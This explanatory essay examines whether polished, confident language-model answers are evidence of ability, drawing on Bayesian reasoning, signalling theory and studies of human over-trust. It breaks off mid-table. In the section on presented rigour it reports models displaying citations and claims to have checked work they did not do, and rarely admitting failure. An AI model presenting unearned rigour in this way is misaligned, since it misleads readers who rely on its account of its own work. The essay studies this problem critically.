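# Confident answers from language models as evidence of capability

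## When does an answer count as evidence of ability?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two stages. During pretraining, the program predicts each next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. As Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) describe in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, the training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and uses the error to adjust the model's parameters. During post-training, developers have the model write whole answers, score them, and adjust the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's ratings or from a check against a known solution. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online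 news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

People now ask language models research questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and get back orderly, confident answers. Wrong answers usually read much like right ones, so the reader has to decide what to conclude from an answer that looks like an expert's work.

### What is on the page, and what is not

Fluency is how well formed, easy to read and natural a text is, whether or not it is true. A very fluent answer can be badly wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several language models took the qualifying exam for members of the Polish National Board of Appeal. The examining committee thought their style and language exceptionally good, but in the written test every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The models often cited statutes that do not exist, or applied real ones where they were irrelevant.

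Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty an answer conveys through its tone, its wording or a stated percentage. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges, all former Mathematical Olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, to grade 5,062 proofs by six models. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions the researchers analysed, only 114 contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from OpenAI's o3.

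Presented rigour means the visible marks of careful work: steps, citations, technical terms, and claims to have checked. A model can supply all of these without having done the work. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, expert graders assessed answers to a research-level problem in discrete mathematics for which models produced plausible-sounding papers and impossible constructions. One grader rejected the construction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer after finding a result indicating that no such construction can exist.

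Capability is what a system can do reliably across a stated range of tasks, rather than what it did once. Readers have to infer it, whereas they can see the other three on the page. A philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) holds that a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", which leaves room for dispute about competence and performance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a question as within a model's capability when the probability of a correct answer reaches a set threshold, a condition meant to exclude lucky guesses. By that definition, one success shows only that the probability is above zero. One failure is about equally weak evidence, because a model may fail an item through an unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that extracts the answer, as *Data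 and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out.

### Three claims

A reader impressed by an answer may draw any of these conclusions from it:

- The answer is correct.
- The system reached it by reasoning that would work on similar problems.
- The system is broadly capable.

Checking the text of an answer can settle whether it is correct. An expert can go through the argument, or someone can rerun the calculation, without knowing anything about the system that produced the answer. The check provides little evidence about the other two claims, because a correct result may come from a guess, from a published solution in the training data, or from two errors that cancel.

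The Open Proof Corpus illustrates how wide the gap between a right answer and sound reasoning can be. On a set of competition problems with definite final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 did about equally well when judged by final answer alone. When Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's fell by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

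Even a valid proof does not fully establish that the reasoning would carry over to other problems. The proof may have been in the model's training data, and the written steps may not have determined the answer. Testing the model on new problems of the same type, with the quantities, wording or setting changed, gives more direct evidence. If the model keeps solving them, memory and luck become poor explanations for its success.

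Evidence of broad capability has to come from many kinds of task. Large comparisons are fairly encouraging here, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reviews this work, including a study by Ilić and Gignac that found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks and 156 models and attributed 75% of the variation to one common factor. Other analyses divide ability more finely. One study covered in *One Capability or Many?* extracted eight factors from 60 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single capability number and found that it predicts scores well, although some models are specialists. But these correlations are between scores averaged over many questions, so they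 are useful to someone who knows how a model did on a whole test and of very little use to someone who has read one answer.

People often generalize too far from a result, whether it is a success or a failure. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, estimated that 52.5% of abstracts turn a test of one model, in one configuration, into a claim about language models as a class. "LLMs fail at this" goes as far beyond the evidence as "AI can do this". *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the more general point that a result can justify several limited conclusions without justifying a chain of inferences built from them, so each step in the chain needs its own support.

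### The likelihood ratio

How much support does a polished answer give? Probability theory has a standard way to work this out. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

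The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation E is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that in medical testing this ratio equals the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, so an observation that the hypothesis predicts is worthless as evidence if the opposite hypothesis predicts it just as well.

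Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a system can solve a certain type of problem. Suppose also that capable systems write a polished answer 98% of the time and incapable ones 95% of the time. Assume that answers from capable systems pass expert review 90% of the time and those from incapable systems 5% of the time. These numbers are made up for illustration. Each row of the table starts again from 30%.

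| Observation | If capable | If incapable | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished answer | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 31% |
| Unpolished answer | 2% | 5% | 0.40 | 15% |
| Passes refereeing | 90% | 5% | 18 | 89% |
| Fails refereeing | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 4% |

For the polished answer, 0.43 × 1.03 gives odds of about 0.44, which is a probability of about 31%. For the pass, 0.43 × 18 gives odds of about 7.7, or 89%. Polish is weak evidence of ability in this example because the incapable nearly always produce it too. A reader who looks only at the "if capable" column would miss this and think polish the better indicator, since it appears there at 98% against 90% for the pass. Having met many capable experts, and so seen a lot of polish, could encourage the same mistake.

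An unpolished answer would be much more informative, because it would halve the estimate, but on these numbers the reader would see one only about 4% of the time. Collecting many polished answers does not help much either. Even if each counted as independent evidence, it would take about 93 of them to equal one refereeing pass, and they would not be independent, because a system that writes smoothly on one problem will generally write smoothly on the next.

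The strength of refereeing as evidence depends almost entirely on how many answers from incapable systems the referees let through. If they let through 30% instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 18 to 3, and a pass would leave the estimated probability that the system is capable at 56%. It is therefore important to measure how often experts miss errors. The prior also matters, since a reader who initially gave the system a 5% chance of being capable would reach only 49% after a pass from the stricter referees.

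Educational testing has long used the same structure. Cognitive diagnostic models, a family of statistical models, include a "slip" probability that a test-taker who has every skill a question requires will get it wrong, and a "guess" probability that one who lacks a required skill will get it right. In the refereeing example, the slip rate is 10% and the guess rate is 5%. Jo and Wilson (2025), who describe these models in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference of this kind, although evaluators usually present it as a direct measurement. They add that theories of human testing treat errors as random noise, whereas a language model's performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. A guess rate measured in one set-up may well be wrong for another.

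Polish used to be stronger evidence of ability. Signalling theory attributes this to the time and some command of the subject that good technical prose required. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when such prose takes less effort. More complex writing went with higher peer assessments of scientific merit in manuscripts that people wrote unaided, but with lower assessments in manuscripts written with a language model's help. The assisted manuscripts still had human authors, who chose to use a model, perhaps because they were weaker writers or in more of a hurry, so the finding does not transfer directly to answers that a model writes alone. It does show that the likelihood ratio for polished writing depends on the population of writers, so a way of judging prose that works for one population can mislead in another.

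### Comparing models and comparing answers

Over the long run, better models do write better. Mahowald and colleagues show how successive generations of systems continue the phrase "The meaning of life is." A model built on three-word sequences from *Moby Dick* and a neural network of the mid-2010s both produce nonsense, GPT-2 produces grammatical sentences of doubtful meaning, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 produce text that a person might have written. Ranking these five systems by their prose would also have ranked them correctly by ability.

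Judging ability by fluency stops working once every system under comparison writes well, and models reach that point early. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training. The model scored above 80% on a test covering 67 grammatical and related phenomena within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about what a person with a false belief would think. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that the model it examined began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, with no matching jump in tests of school mathematics or general knowledge. Both studies concern early training, and the systems people consult about research are far beyond that stage. Still, the results suggest that fluency identifies very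 weak models but does little to distinguish among the rest.

Among strong models, finer qualities of style might still be evidence of ability. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) rated 13 models on 382 competition problems, comparing only correct solutions. They rated how concise the proofs were, how little computation they required, how simple the ideas were and how varied the methods were. These ratings had correlations with accuracy of between 0.2 and 0.4, which are hard to distinguish from zero with only 13 models.

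They then repeated the comparison with the wrong solutions included, which is closer to the position of a reader who cannot tell which solutions are wrong. The ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 93.4% of the problems correctly, now ranked below Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34.3%, on all four qualities. Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions often gave a very high-level argument that was invalid but short and easy to follow. A reader choosing between these two models by elegance would have chosen the less accurate one.

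Most readers know which model they are using and want to know whether to believe its answer, rather than which model to choose. In another invented example, a strong model is right 90% of the time and polished 98% of the time, while a weak one is right 40% of the time and polished 60% of the time. Within each model, polished answers are no more likely to be right than unpolished ones. If a reader gets an answer from one of the two models, picked at random, it has a 65% chance of being correct. Seeing that the answer is polished raises the chance to 71%, because the strong model is more likely to have written it. Once the reader learns that the strong model wrote it, the chance is 90% whether or not the answer is polished, because polish only helped identify the model.

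The Open Proof Corpus allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for real answers, using the absence of any statement of failure in a solution as the evidence. Every correct solution presumably lacks such a statement, and so did at least 93% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1.07, enough to raise a solution's chance of being correct from the corpus's overall 43% to about 45%. Nearly all of that increase comes from o3. The other five models produced only five statements of failure between them, so for those models the absence of one was practically no evidence that a solution was correct.

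## Why do readers take fluent, confident prose as a sign of knowledge?

Until a few years ago, people wrote almost everything that anyone read, and a person who could explain a difficult subject clearly had usually studied it. Readers could therefore sensibly treat good technical prose as a sign of knowledge, though it sometimes misled them. Most of the conditions that made this sensible don't hold when a language model does the writing.

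### Prose as a costly signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal an ability that nobody can observe directly. His main example was education. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see whether the applicant has done something difficult, such as finishing a degree. Suppose the difficult thing costs able people less effort than it costs others. If the reward for doing it lies between the two costs, only the able will find it worthwhile, and the employer will be right to treat it as a sign of ability. The condition is

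cost to the able < reward < cost to the less able

In an example with invented numbers, a clear technical memo earns its author the equivalent of ten hours' pay. A writer who knows the subject needs four hours to produce it, and one who does not would need twenty, so only the first writes it. If a language model cuts the time to ten minutes for both, both will write the memo, and readers can no longer use it to tell which writer knows the subject. A memo that took each of them eight hours would be a lot of work, but both would still write it, so effort alone does not make a memo a sign of knowledge.

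Spence's model does not directly describe a language model that answers a question by itself, because the language model does not weigh effort against reward. Spence's comparison of effort still applies, though. A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation to write a page of confident prose whether the content is right or wrong.

### What confidence used to risk

Confident statements are easy to make, but a person who makes them and turns out to be wrong may lose credibility. That gives listeners some reason to believe a confident speaker. As a result, people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often, a habit Paul Price and Eric Stone called the confidence heuristic.

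*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) reports three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities matched the results fairly well, while the other's were too extreme. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about equally often, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct judgments the students thought each adviser had made.

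Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge works only if somebody notices the errors. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had people estimate strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%, and within each group some were always right in the opening rounds and others always wrong. When participants learned the true weight after each photograph, they rated confident advisers who were wrong as less credible than hesitant advisers who were wrong, with average ratings of 2.2 and 2.8.

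In a second study with 377 participants, Sah and colleagues varied access to this feedback. On average, participants who received none moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's, and 60% of the way to a hesitant one's. Whether the adviser was right made no detectable difference. Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. In another group, where participants could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

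Asking a model a research question is a lot like being in the group that had to pay. Readers usually ask because finding the answer themselves would take hours or require expertise, and a confident tone may discourage them from doing that work. The model's tone also doesn't put anyone's reputation at stake the way a colleague's would. The developer may suffer if its model is often wrong, but one bad answer to one reader does it little harm.

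Not everyone follows the heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments in which people inclined to think reflectively considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, presumably because an expert would know how uncertain the subject is. This preference disappeared when other cues suggested that the situation was highly certain. Most readers probably see a textbook mathematics question as such a situation, even when the answer they are given is wrong.

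### Easy reading, good delivery and jargon

Psychologists have also studied cues that have no connection with the speaker's knowledge. Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. It is a property of the reader's experience, whereas fluency as discussed so far is a property of the text, though well-formed text is presumably easier to process. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists print fonts, legible handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent among the influences on processing fluency.

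Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether a claim seems truer when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements were in colours that were easy to read, such as dark blue or red, and others were in harder ones, such as yellow. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often.

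The effect was small, with a standardised difference of 0.13 between the conditions. By comparison, a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect of repeating a statement at 0.49. The experiment also varied the colour of single sentences, which is very different from varying the quality of an argument. It is decent evidence that ease of reading can influence judged truth, but it gives little support to the idea that ease of reading explains much of the trust people place in polished writing.

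A later paper, *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people learn to use ease as a cue to truth because, in their experience, easy statements tend to be true. In one of its experiments, after training that reversed the link between ease and truth, participants showed the opposite of the usual effect. This suggests that people can unlearn the cue, but Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the reversal harder to produce when the training used repeated statements instead of colour contrast.

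The Dr. Fox lecture is a famous demonstration that an audience can admire nonsense. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him an impressive false biography and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as a mixture of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The actor gave it three times, to 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators in all. They rated it clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense.

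*The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes the hypothesis that experienced students can feel satisfied that they have learned something from meaningless content if the lecture is impressive enough. The results of the 1973 study support this less well than its fame suggests. The actor's title, biography and appearance could all have impressed the audience, so the study cannot isolate the effect of his delivery. Finding a talk stimulating is also different from believing that one has learned from it. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video to look for another explanation, and concluded that "educational seduction" could be ruled out.

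A follow-up study varied the content of a lecture separately from its delivery. Students did better on a test after lectures with more content, but their ratings reflected the difference only when the delivery was dull. When it was lively, they rated thin and substantial lectures about equally. This is more worrying for readers of model answers than the original finding, because it suggests that uniformly good presentation can hide differences in substance that they would otherwise notice.

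Technical vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without a logically irrelevant remark about the brain. The remark made bad explanations more satisfying to laypeople and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts, who were best able to assess it.

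### When good prose became cheap

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how writing lost its value as a signal on Freelancer.com, a labour market where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short proposal, like a cover letter. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job. On a small subset, the model's scores were about as close to a human reader's as two readers' scores were to each other. They also used the platform's click data to estimate how long each worker had spent on the application.

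Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, tailoring worked roughly as Spence's model predicts. More tailored proposals generally took more effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances with employers as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149.

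After ChatGPT's release, employers became much less willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job, and tailoring stopped predicting whether the worker they hired would complete it. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better tailored ones had taken less time to write.

Galdin and Silbert also estimate that if written proposals carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT, so they do not measure how hiring changed. The before-and-after comparison uses real behaviour, but other things changed at the same time. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which might itself have led employers to read each one less carefully.

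For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected a much larger dataset of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). It is the source of the finding already mentioned, that more complex writing goes with better assessments of unaided manuscripts but worse assessments of assisted ones. To detect probable use of a model, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They measured complexity with a standard formula based on sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024.

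This pattern held for the chance of publication among some 264,000 manuscripts written since 2023. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, and when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity. Their detector works only on abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily. The data also end before reasoning models arrived, so the models studied are now old.

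Polished prose had always partly reflected ease with English rather than scientific ability. After authors began using a language model, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, relative to similar authors who did not use one. In two of the three repositories, the rise was nearly 90% among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom would have been writing in a second language. Clear English had been hard for them to produce for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Judging their work by its prose was unfair, and losing that signal benefits anyone who can find another way to judge it.

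### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues argue that a system can write well about a subject without understanding it. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Making a verb agree with a distant subject takes formal competence. Functional competence includes logical and mathematical reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people know and want.

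The distinction between using language well and reasoning well rests partly on evidence from the human brain. The areas that process language differ from those that handle arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost much of their language to severe aphasia can still do both. But most adults can both speak and reason, so listeners rarely meet someone who speaks perfectly about a subject but cannot reason about it at all, and they have little practice in noticing when this happens.

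When Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal from functional competence, they judged that large models had largely mastered the first but remained patchy in the second. The judgment about functional competence now needs qualifying, because GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the mathematics comparison by Petrov and colleagues can't reasonably be called patchy. But the way models reached this level fits the original argument quite well. Mahowald and colleagues expected functional abilities to need specialised training or additional components, rather than to follow from predicting text, and much of the recent progress has come from post-training that rewards correct solutions.

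A model can improve in one functional ability without improving in the others, and two models with the same formal competence can still differ widely in functional competence, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Step-3.5-Flash did in that comparison. Readers therefore cannot assume that a fluent model has the particular competence a question requires. Nor can they assume that it lacks functional competence, though that was a reasonable default a few years ago.

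### How sure a machine seems

Readers also bring expectations about machines that have nothing to do with the text. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments on how people judge another agent's confidence. In the first, 113 participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then estimated its confidence from 0 to 100. They gave higher estimates when the agent answered quickly and when it was right. Easier images also raised their estimates, but only when the agent got them right. These cues are sensible because people's own confidence varies in the same way.

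Participants also attributed more confidence to machines than to people who performed identically, with averages of 54 for a robot and 46 for a person. The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures and changed only the label, to "computer algorithm". It shrank to 4 points when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population, and disappeared overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face. In another experiment, participants received advice on their own choices and changed their minds more often when the advice came from the algorithm.

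To test the explanation, the last experiment first showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better history as more confident, at 59 against 55. So part of the confidence people perceive in a machine comes from their existing beliefs about its accuracy. None of the agents in these experiments wrote anything, so the results cannot show how these beliefs combine with confident prose. But they suggest that a model could seem confident to a reader even if its wording were neutral.

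Readers may judge speed differently in written answers. Washington Square News (2026) reports an experiment at New York University in which 240 people rated slower chatbot responses as more useful and intelligent, although the delay did not affect their quality. In a person, a quick choice suggests certainty, while a slow answer to a hard question suggests thought. People seem to judge machines the same way, even when the experimenter has set the delay.

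### Does eloquence still count for anything?

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, writes in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that "eloquence is not evidence of understanding". He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, whereas people referred to facts, past events and experience. He uses the word "epistemia" for an observer's inability to distinguish simulated knowledge from real knowledge any longer.

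Quattrociocchi goes further and claims that models cannot represent truth at all, and so cannot detect when they are making something up. The experiment does not establish this, because a model's justification is itself generated text and may be a poor guide to how the model reached its rating. A system that could only imitate the sound of reasoning also seems unlikely to solve nine out of ten unfamiliar competition problems, although some of them may resemble problems in its training data. His advice does not depend on the larger claim, because eloquence is weak evidence of understanding whenever systems without understanding are just as eloquent, however the successful systems work internally.

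One reply is that fluency may become a sign of quality again as models improve. If nearly all fluent answers were correct, believing them would usually work. In *Fluency is not evidence of quality*, Rowe accepts that the gap between model and expert output is closing, and expects that flaws such as invented references will stop being a reliable giveaway. He still concludes that fluency is noise. He seems mainly concerned with education, where a teacher wants to know whether a student has thought about the subject. He is surely right there, because a perfect essay from a model reveals nothing about the student. Someone who only wants a correct answer has more reason to welcome the improvement.

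Even that reader, though, would benefit from the model's accuracy and not its prose, which still could not help anyone find the remaining errors. Greater accuracy could even make those errors harder to catch. If *Reversing the Truth Effect* is right that people learn from experience how much to trust text that is easy to read, long use of a mostly accurate model will teach them to trust fluent text more. They would then be unlikely to unlearn that trust unless someone regularly showed them the mistakes.

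## How much do people over-trust fluent model answers?

Over-trust means believing an answer more than its accuracy warrants, and overreliance means acting on a wrong answer as a result. Researchers measure over-trust by asking people how likely answers are to be right and comparing these estimates with how often the answers are right. They measure overreliance by giving people wrong answers and counting how many of those answers people adopt. Lay readers do badly on both measures. It is much less clear how often this misleads people in ordinary use, partly because several experiments used questions or instructions that made the model wrong unusually often.

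### Belief and accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' trust in an answer with the model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigns to that answer. Users don't see this probability. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short trivia questions, they had the model answer, asked it whether its answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

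The 301 participants, recruited online, were native English speakers living in the United States. Each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

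To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Steyvers and colleagues found that the calibration error was much larger for readers' confidence in the models' answers than for the models' internal confidence, and they call the difference the calibration gap. The error is the difference between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers and weighted by group size. If readers are 90% confident on average in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that group's error is 30 percentage points. For GPT-3.5's answers, readers' error was about 29 percentage points. On the multiple-choice questions, the error arose mainly because readers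 overestimated the models.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions on which the model's internal confidence ranged roughly evenly from low to high, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. A person used to a more accurate model would look overconfident on such a set, even if their trust was about right for the questions they normally ask.

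This objection applies less to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because someone who trusts every answer too much can still trust the right ones more. The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60, a difference called the discrimination gap.

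As a simplified case, suppose a reader either believes or doubts each answer, and is as likely to doubt a right answer as to believe a wrong one. A reader who scores 0.59 then believes 59% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A score of 0.75 gives a ratio of 3. If half of all the answers are right, then 59% of the answers the reader believes are right, compared with 75% of the answers that pass the test scoring 0.75.

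The participants had little to go on except the text. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The score of about 0.59 is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a lay reader can judge from a model's default explanation whether the answer is correct.

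### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 participants explanations that differed in length and in how much confidence they expressed. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

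Participants trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation, and more still when the explanation was long, whether or not the answer was right. Length made answers look more rigorous but did not help participants find the errors. Their score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured there being no real difference.

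The stated level of certainty strongly affected people's trust. They trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where it happened to match. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation, because no participant had actually used a model that reliably hedged its weaker answers. The participants' own answers became no more accurate, since someone who recognises a doubtful answer still needs to know a better one.

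These experiments varied the length and certainty of the answers, which were all fluent. The results therefore show that people over-trust fluent answers, but not how much of that trust is due to fluency.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how people respond to confident wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They first had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, telling them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. On average across the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The average was 39% for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o got about 22% of all the questions wrong, so strong wording was a slight sign that its answer was right. For the Llama models, accuracy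 did not differ significantly with the strength of the wording.

The researchers then showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and had them choose between relying on the model and looking the answer up. Participants relied heavily on strongly worded openings in every language. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, as Japanese speakers themselves often do, but participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English, which cancelled the benefit of the hedging.

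The task isolates the effect of wording, but it differs from reading a real answer because participants had no content to judge. Rathi and colleagues also note earlier findings that models rarely express certainty or doubt in words unless prompted, and that people rely even more on a plain statement than on one containing a phrase like "It's definitely". If so, people rely most on the style that models ordinarily use.

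### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled whether an AI assistant's advice was right. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory worked on seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

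Of the 359 participants, 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and an obvious but wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.16, so the fact that a participant accepted an answer was very weak evidence that it was right.

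The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. People without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the advice's effect, and is given here for the first experiment and for the third, which tested payment and feedback.

| Experiment | Right without assistant | Right when advice was correct | Right when advice was wrong |
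|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns understate the effect of reading the advice because they include puzzles where participants could have opened the chat but didn't.

About half of the advice in the first experiment was wrong, but people with access to the assistant solved more puzzles, about 51% compared with 46% for those without it. The assistant was roughly as accurate as they were, so following it was not a bad policy for someone who could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their confidence was harder to defend, since it averaged 77%, about 26 points above their accuracy, compared with 65%, about 20 points above accuracy, for people without the assistant. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly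 less confident.

The second experiment, with 485 participants, tested a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made people less selective about which advice to follow. Even without the limit, people were not very selective, following 80% of the correct advice they read and 75% of the wrong advice.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they read, compared with 20% in the other group. But wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points from what they achieved without the assistant. The other group's accuracy fell less, by about 12 points, because that group could have solved fewer of the puzzles alone.

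The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. That matters because people with research questions may have a strong incentive to be right but rarely get immediate feedback.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A reader who cannot check an answer can also leave the question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people do this when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle or the vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer.

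The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, the model that solved about a third of the competition problems in the comparison by Petrov and colleagues. The researchers asked about details that web texts would rarely mention, and the model got them wrong almost every time. Participants could ask for its answer in experiments 1a to 3 and saw it automatically in experiment 4. In the rows marked "paid", participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining.

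| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
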